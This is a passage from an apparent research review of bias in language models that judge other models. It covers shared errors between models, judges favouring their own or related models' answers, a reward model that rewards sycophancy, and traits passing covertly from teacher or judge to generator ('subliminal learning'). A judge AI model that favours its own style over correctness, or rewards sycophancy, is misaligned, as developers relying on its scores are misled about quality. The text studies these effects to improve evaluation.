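CAPA's estimate of chance agreement is crude because it assumes that unrelated models fail on random questions and choose evenly among the wrong options. Real questions vary in difficulty, and some wrong options are far more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among the 15 models tested, those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because one option was attractive. Two unrelated students might also choose the same wrong option for that reason.

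Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimate both effects from the other models in the study. Their first index measures excess joint failure:

average over questions of (easiness)ʷ × (1 if both fail, otherwise 0, minus p₁p₂)

Easiness is the share of the other models that answer correctly, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' estimated chances of failing a question of that difficulty. The exponent w sets how much extra weight easy questions get. Suppose two models each have a 10 per cent chance of failing an easy question. If their errors were independent, both would fail it 1 per cent of the time, so a joint failure adds 0.99 before weighting. On a hard question that each fails 90 per cent of the time, a joint failure adds only 0.19.

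A second index measures whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option more often than the options' popularity would predict. If three wrong options attract 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the other models' mistakes, two unrelated models that are both wrong would choose the same one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the options were equally popular. For both indices, the audit simulates unrelated models thousands of times and checks whether the real pair scores higher than the simulated pairs, with a correction for testing many pairs.

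Among 18 models from six families, the audit found significant dependence between models in the same family, and between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three companies. The indices also predicted which models a judge would mark too generously. Kuai and colleagues estimated the indices on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then had three judges mark answers in law and business. They compared each judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) on each model with its overall precision. The shortfall correlated with the two indices at 0.51 and 0.52, but with plain agreement on errors at −0.11. On a separate mathematics test, the shortfall correlated with the indices at 0.44 and 0.46.

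These correlations probably overstate the effect of dependence, because they do not adjust for how accurate the judged model is. A judge's precision is lower on weaker models even when it treats every model alike. The judge in the earlier table that accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers has a precision of 87 per cent on a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, but would reach 98 per cent on one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The first index is also sensitive to w. On the mathematics test its correlation was 0.44 with w = 1, 0.28 with w = 2 and 0.03 with no weighting.

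Multiple-choice tests add another artefact, because an unsure model may favour a particular letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found that letter preference was the largest pattern in their errors after accounting for overall skill. It came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for such preferences by comparing shared mistakes with random reshufflings of each model's own wrong answers. One of its comparisons between GPT-4.1 and Claude had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few for a significant result.

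The audit detects pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it misses errors that all the models share, because it estimates difficulty from other models. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question looks hard and the wrong option looks tempting, so the audit subtracts the error as background.

### Is the overlap growing?

Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

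Faulty answer keys could explain part of the measured overlap in errors, especially between accurate models. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong keys, and two models answer those 30 questions correctly. Their matching correct answers are then counted as 30 shared errors. If each model also makes 300 real mistakes on the other questions, the faulty keys account for one in eleven of its recorded errors. If each makes only 30, they account for half.

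The 2026 evidence shows that the overlap persists but does not settle whether it still rises with ability. Chen reports correlations without relating them to accuracy. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and treat ability as something to control for. They note that the stronger models now make few mistakes on several of the benchmarks. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds agreement rising from one generation of models to the next but calls the trend only suggestive, partly because newer models also differ in scale. Agreement did not rise across successive models from one company over a few months.

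*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is evidence against this trend. Across 62 tasks, the shortcomings of the two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, correlated at only 0.12, while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. The 0.12 figure comes from a single pair of strong models, and it conflicts with the audit by Kuai and colleagues, which found a link between the same two families. The trend was well supported for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but whether it holds for current models is an open question.

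### When a judge prefers its own answers

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models score their own answers above those of other models, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. But the models may score their own answers higher because those answers really are better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Much of the preference was deserved. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct 97 per cent of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other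 was right, it still preferred its own 86 per cent of the time. Weaker judges made this mistake less often. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict also made it less common.

The two figures are compatible because a strong model's own answer is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such comparisons, and it prefers that answer in 940 of those and in 34 of the other 40. Then about 97 per cent of its preferences for its own answer are correct. Best-of-n on hard questions, however, depends on which answer the model prefers in the 40 comparisons where its own is wrong.

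Even the 86 per cent may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a question might well choose any plausible wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often the judge votes for a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. This is close to the test for shared error, which also compares equally bad answers from different sources. But if the other model made the same mistake as the judge, the comparison subtracts that shared error. A small excess would suggest that the judge does not especially favour its own writing, but it would not show that the judge is reliable for best-of-n, because the judge would still be picking wrong answers.

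Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same nine models judge them. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it is from its family)

If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people rate 0.5 receives 0.65 from the judge that wrote it and 0.40 from an equally lenient judge of another family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Noise in the human ratings could inflate γ for strong models, because the regression then controls for only part of their real advantage in quality.

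*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a language model gives its own answer with the rank other models give the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding names offers little protection. A mistake that the other models share with the one that wrote the answer would not show up in this comparison.

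### What scores alone cannot reveal

That weakness is a general one. The proof that a panel's scores cannot expose an error common to all its judges takes only a few lines. Afrin and Shihab start from their split of each score into quality, offset and response error. Choose any function h of the answer that averages zero over the generator's answers, and define

new quality = quality + h

new response error = response error − h, for every judge

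The two changes cancel, so every score and every disagreement between judges stays the same. The new errors still average zero, as the definition requires. Two different accounts of which answers are good therefore fit the scores perfectly, and you can't tell which is correct from any statistic computed from the scores.

Suppose three judges all give answer A 8 points and answer B 6. Those scores may be correct, or A may be worth 6 and B 8, with all three judges overrating A by 2 points and underrating B by 2. The scores would be identical in both cases, so a hundred more judges who agreed would not show which case is true.

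Getting past this limit requires information beyond the scores, and logic can provide some of it. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, we can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false. Suppose two models jointly accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also jointly accept the true one. The contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6 per cent.

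The other 4 cases are harder, because at least one of the models accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, without contradicting itself. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false. The method works least well on consistent models, because their shared errors produce no contradictions.

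### Two anchors with unrelated errors

An anchor from outside the panel is the more general remedy, but noise in the anchor can be mistaken for error that the judges share. Suppose the judges' average response error is e, with variance v, and the anchor equals true quality plus an error η. Subtracting the anchor from the average score gives e − η. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the result is v plus the variance of η, exactly as if all the judges shared an extra error with that variance.

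Afrin and Shihab show that a second anchor can remove this noise. Subtract each anchor separately, multiply the two results and average over many answers:

average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = v − average of eη₁ − average of eη₂ + average of η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only v remains. In simulations that met this condition, the method came within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, however noisy the anchors were.

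The condition is hard to meet in practice, and breaking it can make the judges look better than they are. Suppose both anchors are language models that carry half of the judges' error plus unrelated noise. The formula then gives v − v/2 − v/2 + v/4, which is a quarter of the true variance, and it gives zero if the anchors share the judges' error completely.

Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one must have been a poor guide to quality there. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. If only correctness matters, this anchor has no error, and the second anchor is no longer needed to remove noise. The estimates were also imprecise. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the allowance for sampling error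 was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

For open-ended answers, the remaining option is to use human raters. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the trained raters all gave the same score 81 per cent of the time. But most answers were good, which made agreement by chance likely, and after correcting for chance their agreement averaged only 0.28 out of 1. The raters' errors may also be related to the judges' errors, because many judges learned from human preferences.

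## How a learned judge comes to inherit biases

A learned judge has three likely sources of bias: the base model it starts from, the answers in its training data, and labels or text from a related model. Finding that two models share errors does not show which source is responsible. Researchers can separate the sources by changing one part of training and holding the others fixed, though few experiments have done this cleanly.

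### The base model

The best-controlled evidence concerns the starting weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. It uses exhaustive token search, in which each reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a small piece of text, often a whole word, that a language model reads or writes at one time. The resulting ranking is complete, so it shows any strangely high-scoring answers that a sample could miss.

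In an earlier study, the same team found that the choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in how differently reward models ranked tokens. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

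To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary of agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). They had the models rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the scores depend on what the words mean as answers and not just on how familiar they are. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.7 against 2.3 on average), but the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

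The results were less clear with a second dictionary, of moral terms. Models from the same family ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a difference in values.

Model size confounded the comparison among the ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same split in language models that had not been trained as judges. They found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

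They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. In the earlier formula, the optimal generator gives each answer its starting probability times exp(score/β), so anyone who knows the probabilities before and after can work backwards to the score, up to an offset:

implicit score = β × log(q/p)

Here p is the answer's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. The formula misbehaves for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

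weighted score = (p + q)/2 × log(q/p)

If a word's probability rises from 5 to 60 per cent, its weighted score is 0.81. A junk token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger log ratio (6.9 against 2.5), but its weighted score is practically zero. With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

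The decisive experiment was to train new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference pairs, loss and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed. On subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome it.

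That figure should not be taken as a general threshold. It applies to two dimensions of value and two small base models, and Christian and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model persisted at 106,000 pairs and, on the 77,000-pair dataset, seemed if anything to widen during training. The second is a family of published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, where the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions was still striking. Their developers had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text while training it to score, which may have preserved its preferences too.

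The new reward models were also trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited bias, but the study did not test this.

These results show that a judge inherits values, but they don't establish that it inherits blind spots, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. Showing inherited blind spots would require training judges from different base models on the same data and checking which of a generator's factual or logical mistakes each judge misses.

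Still, an inherited preference matters more when the generator has the same base model, because training then counts it twice. With the drift penalty, the optimal generator's odds between two answers are

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in score/β)

Suppose a generator starts out four times as likely to write "Freedom" as "Love". A neutral judge leaves the odds at 4 to 1. A judge that inherited the same preference multiplies them by four, to 16 to 1, while a judge with an equally strong opposite preference brings them back to even. The same arithmetic would apply if one answer were true and the other were a falsehood that both models had absorbed in pretraining.

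### The answers in the training data

A reward model might also learn to like the writing style of the models whose answers filled its preference pairs. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether rewards rise with how typical an answer is of a particular language model. For a model m, they computed

typicality = log probability of the answer under m ÷ length of the answer in bytes

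relative typicality = typicality under m − median typicality under the other models

The subtraction is needed because some answers are more predictable than others under any model. If an answer averages −0.40 per byte under Llama and −0.50 under the typical other model, its relative typicality for Llama is +0.10. The study used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, five reward models, and 4,800 answers from 24 models to real users' prompts.

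The average absolute correlation between reward and relative typicality across the ten styles was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Squaring this suggests that a typical style accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. Some styles had much stronger correlations, from 0.2 to nearly 0.4 in either direction, which by the same rough measure account for 4 to 16 per cent of the variation.

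If reward models inherited a taste for their own base model's style, it should show in these figures. The paper's appendix has the numbers for four of the five:

| Reward model | Correlation with own base model's style | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B (base: Qwen3-8B) | +0.06 | +0.24 |
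| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (base: Qwen3-0.6B) | −0.05 | +0.37 |
| DeBERTa (base not among the ten) | – | +0.18 |

Three reward models slightly favoured their own base model's style and one slightly disfavoured it, but all four favoured Qwen2.5-7B's style more. Comparing the judges on one style at a time is a fairer test, because a style that goes with good answers should raise every judge's correlation. Only Skywork-Llama-8B rewarded its own base model's style more than every other judge did. The judge built on Qwen3-8B tied with one other for rewarding that model's style least, and the judge built on Qwen3-0.6B rewarded that model's style less than any other judge did. Malik and colleagues had earlier found that reward models rank answers from their own lineage slightly higher on average. Overall, the evidence that judges particularly favour their base model's style is weak.

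The popularity of Qwen2.5-7B's style needs another explanation. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of models common in preference data, but the DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5-7B existed, so it cannot have learned the style from that model's answers. Perhaps answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B tend to be better. The study did not control for quality, which might also explain why both Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with the styles of the old Llama 2 models. Quality cannot explain everything, though, because for most of the judges the correlation with the style of Gemma 3 12B, a newer and larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, was near zero or slightly negative.

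The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, but best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so differences in reward between prompts cannot affect its choice. Fein and colleagues make this point about length, where a correction that almost removed the pooled correlation between reward and length left a clear one among answers to the same prompt. They do not report the style correlations within prompts, so it is unknown how much of the effect could change which answer is chosen.

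Fein and colleagues' results on length give a clearer example of training data shaping a judge's mistakes. For school mathematics problems, they had a model write a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to nearly 480. The old DeBERTa model picked the correct answer over the incorrect one 50 per cent of the time when the correct answer was short and 84 per cent of the time when it was padded, so it largely rewarded length. Developers of newer reward models curated their datasets to prevent this, and those models now err in the opposite direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81 to 56 per cent when the correct answer was padded, and that of the three Skywork models, which share a training recipe but have different base models, fell by 8 to 14 percentage points. This bias against length appears with every base model in the newer group,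 which suggests that it comes from the data or the recipe. Fein and colleagues could reduce it by editing the reward models' activations, but the same method did not work well on the sensitivity to style.

### Judges trained on another model's verdicts

Developers often have a strong language model label the preference pairs and train a cheaper judge on the labels. The judge can then inherit the labeller's preferences, including a preference for the labeller's own answers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a Mistral-7B judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts did well on standard tests of judging but ranked GPT-4's answers too high. The bias persisted in an experiment where GPT-4 and a second labeller had given identical labels, so disagreements between the two cannot be its only cause. In one case that the researchers examined closely,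 the judge rewarded an answer for its vividness and depth of knowledge, both typical of GPT-4, and so missed that it was off topic.

A labeller can also pass on a bias that its instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma labelled pairs of answers according to Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user. The researchers then used the labels to fit a reward model that scores an answer by weighting the items of a rubric. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the model gave answers a higher score for being sycophantic. The researchers could see this because sycophancy was one of the rubric's items, whereas in an ordinary reward model the same preference would be spread across billions of weights.

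### When the judged model learned from the judge's relative

Influence can also run the other way, with the judge left untouched and the model under judgement trained on text from the judge or one of its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study this case. A teacher model writes answers, a student model learns to imitate them, and a judge related to the teacher then scores the student. They distinguish three kinds of relation between teacher and judge:

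- the two are the same model;
- one inherits from the other, either by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs;
- the two belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' text. Students trained on two different teachers' answers then answered the same questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and both teachers judged which student's answers were better.

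The leakage score measures how far the win rate each judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates, as a percentage of that average. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judged its Mistral student better than Gemini's in 55.1 per cent of comparisons, while Gemini judged GPT-4o's student better in 36.8 per cent. The average is 45.95 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9 per cent of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9 per cent, and the leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4 per cent. Because the score is relative, it does not mean that a judge adds 18.4 points to its student's win rate.

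The score also doesn't show which judge is biased. In an evenly matched contest, it would be 18 per cent if each judge favoured its own student by 9 points, and about 19 per cent if GPT-4o were fair and Gemini favoured its student by 18 points. Three annotators therefore compared answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against their majority votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

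For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the relation between teacher and judge grew more distant:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
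| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a Mistral model first learned from GPT-4o or Gemini, and a fresh Mistral model then learned from the first model's answers. GPT-4o and Gemini judged the second model. The bias barely weakened between the two steps, even though the second model was never trained on text written by its judge. A developer who checks only which model wrote the training data would miss this connection.

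The bottom row may exaggerate how quickly the bias fades. The judges there were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker than the others. A weak judge's verdicts are partly random, and randomness pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent. If half of a judge's verdicts were coin flips, a true leakage score of 18 per cent would shrink to 9 per cent.

One pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage. Their average score was −0.1 per cent with Mistral and 1.7 per cent with Qwen, while the other two pairs scored between 16 and 28 per cent. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its pairings with GPT-4o and Gemini scored 10 to 15 per cent, but its pairing with Llama scored −3.5 and 0.9 per cent. A score near zero means that the two judges agree about the students, which would also happen if both overrated GPT-4o's student by 10 points. The annotators'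 votes suggest that Llama was less biased, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a preference that it shares with GPT-4o.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, avoids this weakness by comparing judges with human labels. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. For example, if the related judge picks those answers 15 points more often than people do, and the unrelated judges pick them 5 points more often, the bias is 10 points. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, and GPT-5, a later model from the same company, favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3. GPT-5's bias varied across the five criteria, and on one it went against GPT-4o-mini by 6.2 points.

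### What carries the preference

The leakage score depends heavily on how the student learns from the teacher. In the main experiment, students imitated the teacher's text. Li and colleagues also trained students on human-written data, had them write pairs of answers, and then trained them on the teacher's choice of the better answer in each pair. This gave a leakage score of 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for imitation. When the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7 per cent. A teacher's text therefore transmits far more of what the judge likes than its labels do. This makes sense because a label is only a choice between two answers, while a text gives the student hundreds of words to copy.

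Mixing other data into the training set reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. The researchers varied the teacher's share of the 30,000 examples from 10 per cent upwards and found that leakage rose with the share, with no safe threshold. Smaller students tended to show more leakage. Llama 3 students scored an average of 26.8 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 23.4 per cent at 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur throughout the teacher's text, such as its formatting.

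Style seems to account for a large part of the leakage. The judges could not recognise their own students' writing, with accuracies between 30 and 53 per cent, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time. Another model then rewrote the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while preserving their meaning. For GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 when style was removed, 9.8 when formatting was removed and 11.2 when wording was removed. For Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8 to about 14.5 at best. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming questions.

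To test corrections, Li and colleagues collected comparisons with human labels in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and had GPT-4 judge them. Their measure, error bias, is the difference between two error rates. If the judge picks the student's answer in 30 per cent of the cases that the student should lose, and the rival's answer in 12 per cent of the cases that the student should win, error bias is 18 points. The results were mostly discouraging:

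| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouring its own style | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall bias estimate | 20.7 |
| Subtracting a bias estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting had halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini. The two experiments used different judges, answers and measures, so it is unclear why the results differed. The one correction that worked well requires a held-out set of comparisons similar to the new ones, which a developer may not have for a new kind of task.

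Error bias shows that GPT-4 made real mistakes in favour of its students, but it is weak evidence of how much harm such a judge does in best-of-n. Both measures compare different models' answers, whereas the bias harms best-of-n only if the teacher's style varies among the student's own candidates and appears more often in the worse ones. Li and colleagues did not measure whether it does. Reinforcement learning is riskier because a generator that earns more reward for sounding like the judge can learn to sound even more like it.

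### Traits that travel through meaningless data

Developers could look for style and filter it out, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible trace of it. They named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model on the rest, without giving it the instruction. In some cases, the second model then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

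One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes certain words more likely. Another study traced the effect to the places in the lists where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and found that it disappeared when those places were removed from training.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. They varied the rank of the LoRA add-on, which sets how many trainable weights it has, and the effect was strongest at middling ranks. With Qwen2.5-7B and wolves as the favourite animal, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 at rank 32, but only to 22.0 at rank 256. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared. The share reached 50.4 per cent only when training and testing used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of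 a conversation), and it fell to 12.9 with an empty prompt in testing. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

These results make subliminal learning a doubtful explanation for biases in judges whose developers trained all the weights. They may not settle the question for the largest models, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

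Two follow-ups replace the teacher's text with a judge's verdicts. The trait then passes from the judge to the generator, which is another way for the two to end up alike. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen2.5-7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, with an instruction to love a certain animal, served as the judge. For each list, the researchers calculated

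preference = log probability with the animal instruction − log probability with a neutral instruction

They marked the list with the highest value as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. Training on these pairs increased the generator's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed pairs reduced it. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas, and a second round sometimes strengthened it.

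An ordinary judge would not subtract its own neutral score before giving a verdict. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that in their design this subtraction would remove 96 to 99.6 per cent of a judge's effect on the generator, isolating the trait to an unrealistic degree. They used the judge's full score as the reward. Their generators, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and the score was the probability the judge gave to each list. Each run was paired with another whose judge had a preference for a different animal, so that effects common to both judges cancelled out.

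Of 48 combinations of generator, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a transfer that passed a strict statistical test. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the generator's actual answers changed in only two combinations. Kim and Choi confirmed the cause in two of the combinations by removing only the part of the reward on which the twin judges differed. The transfer disappeared, although the generator moved just as far from its starting point.

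When the judge and generator came from different model families, no combination showed a detectable transfer. Nor did any of 16 combinations with larger judges, even when both models came from the same family. The animal still influenced these judges' scores, but it raised the scores of different lists, which did not happen to push the generator towards the animal. Using a judge from another family therefore seems to block this hidden channel, at least in small models, but it does nothing about visible preferences such as a liking for confident prose.

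Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges instructed to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 training steps, 6 of 12 combinations showed a transfer. In two of those six, the generator had moved away from the judge's preference, so the channel does not pass on traits dependably. In all of these studies, the model that acquired the trait was a generator. No one has tested whether a reward model picks up hidden traits from its training data in the same way.

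### Is model judgement circular in principle?

Some critics think the degree of inheritance is irrelevant. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that using one language model's approval to justify another's claim is circular, however good the models are. On their account, only observations and rules of inference independently shown to be correct can justify a claim. A second model's judgment is neither, so it adds no justification.

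Their central theorem makes three assumptions about a system in which a model can call on tools, some of which are models themselves:

1. The system treats the outputs of the model and of its tools as interchangeable claims.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
3. Claims that models generate can affect whether the system asserts another claim.

Suppose a model generates the claim that a project is risky and calls a "risk expert" tool, which is a second language model. The tool's output supports the claim, the system records that output as an observation, and the claim now counts as confirmed, even though no new fact about the project has entered the system. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable under these assumptions, and that a better second model would not prevent it.

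The theorem covers only systems that do not distinguish between kinds of tool. The paper presents it as a result about design and makes no claim about any model's accuracy. Tools that observe the world, such as sensors and databases, are exempt, as are programs that only sort or calculate from observations. A test that runs a piece of code would presumably be exempt too, but a reward model would not.

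The last step of the proof is weak because it infers that the same process produced both claims from the premise that they are of the same type. Two witnesses both give testimony, but if they saw an accident from different corners, the second statement is evidence about the first. Similarly, how much evidence a second model's verdict provides depends on how its errors relate to the first model's. The measured bias also varies with the choice of models, which it should not do if the circularity came merely from a model judging a model. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, Li and colleagues found an average leakage score of 27.9 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini but only 1.7 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama, although each teacher judged its own student in both cases.

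A defender of the theorem could answer that it concerns justification, and that a verdict may be accurate without anyone being justified in relying on it. This answer has some merit, because a panel's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. The studies that showed judges were mistaken, and not just in disagreement, needed human labels or known answers.

The dispute is then over whether a measured error rate can justify relying on a judge. The best judge in the earlier accept-and-reject table raised the share of right answers from 60 to 87 per cent, and a developer who had measured its error rates against known answers would know how far to trust it. Doctors rely on blood tests in this way, without proof that any single result is correct. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition excludes such a judge because it covers only rules like mathematical derivations and verified algorithms.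 That seems too strict, since it would also exclude blood tests.

Outside observations become more necessary once the generator changes. A judge's error rates are measured on the answers the developer checked, and reinforcement learning keeps producing answers unlike those. A developer who relies on these error rates during training therefore has to keep measuring them, using new known answers or human labels each time.

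## Should the judge be trained on the generator's own outputs?

A developer might keep the generator's answers out of the judge's training data to avoid inherited bias. The judge then has to score a kind of answer it has never seen, and it may miss faults that appear only in those answers. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the generator's answers keep changing while the judge stays the same.

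### Answers and verdicts

A judge's training data can include the generator's answers, the generator's labels for those answers, or both. The answers show the judge the kind of output it will have to score, while the labels teach it to judge as the generator does. Suppose a generator usually says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the labels come from an atlas, every "Sydney" is marked wrong, and the judge sees many examples of the mistake it most needs to catch. If the labels come from the generator, the same answers are marked right, and the judge learns the mistake.

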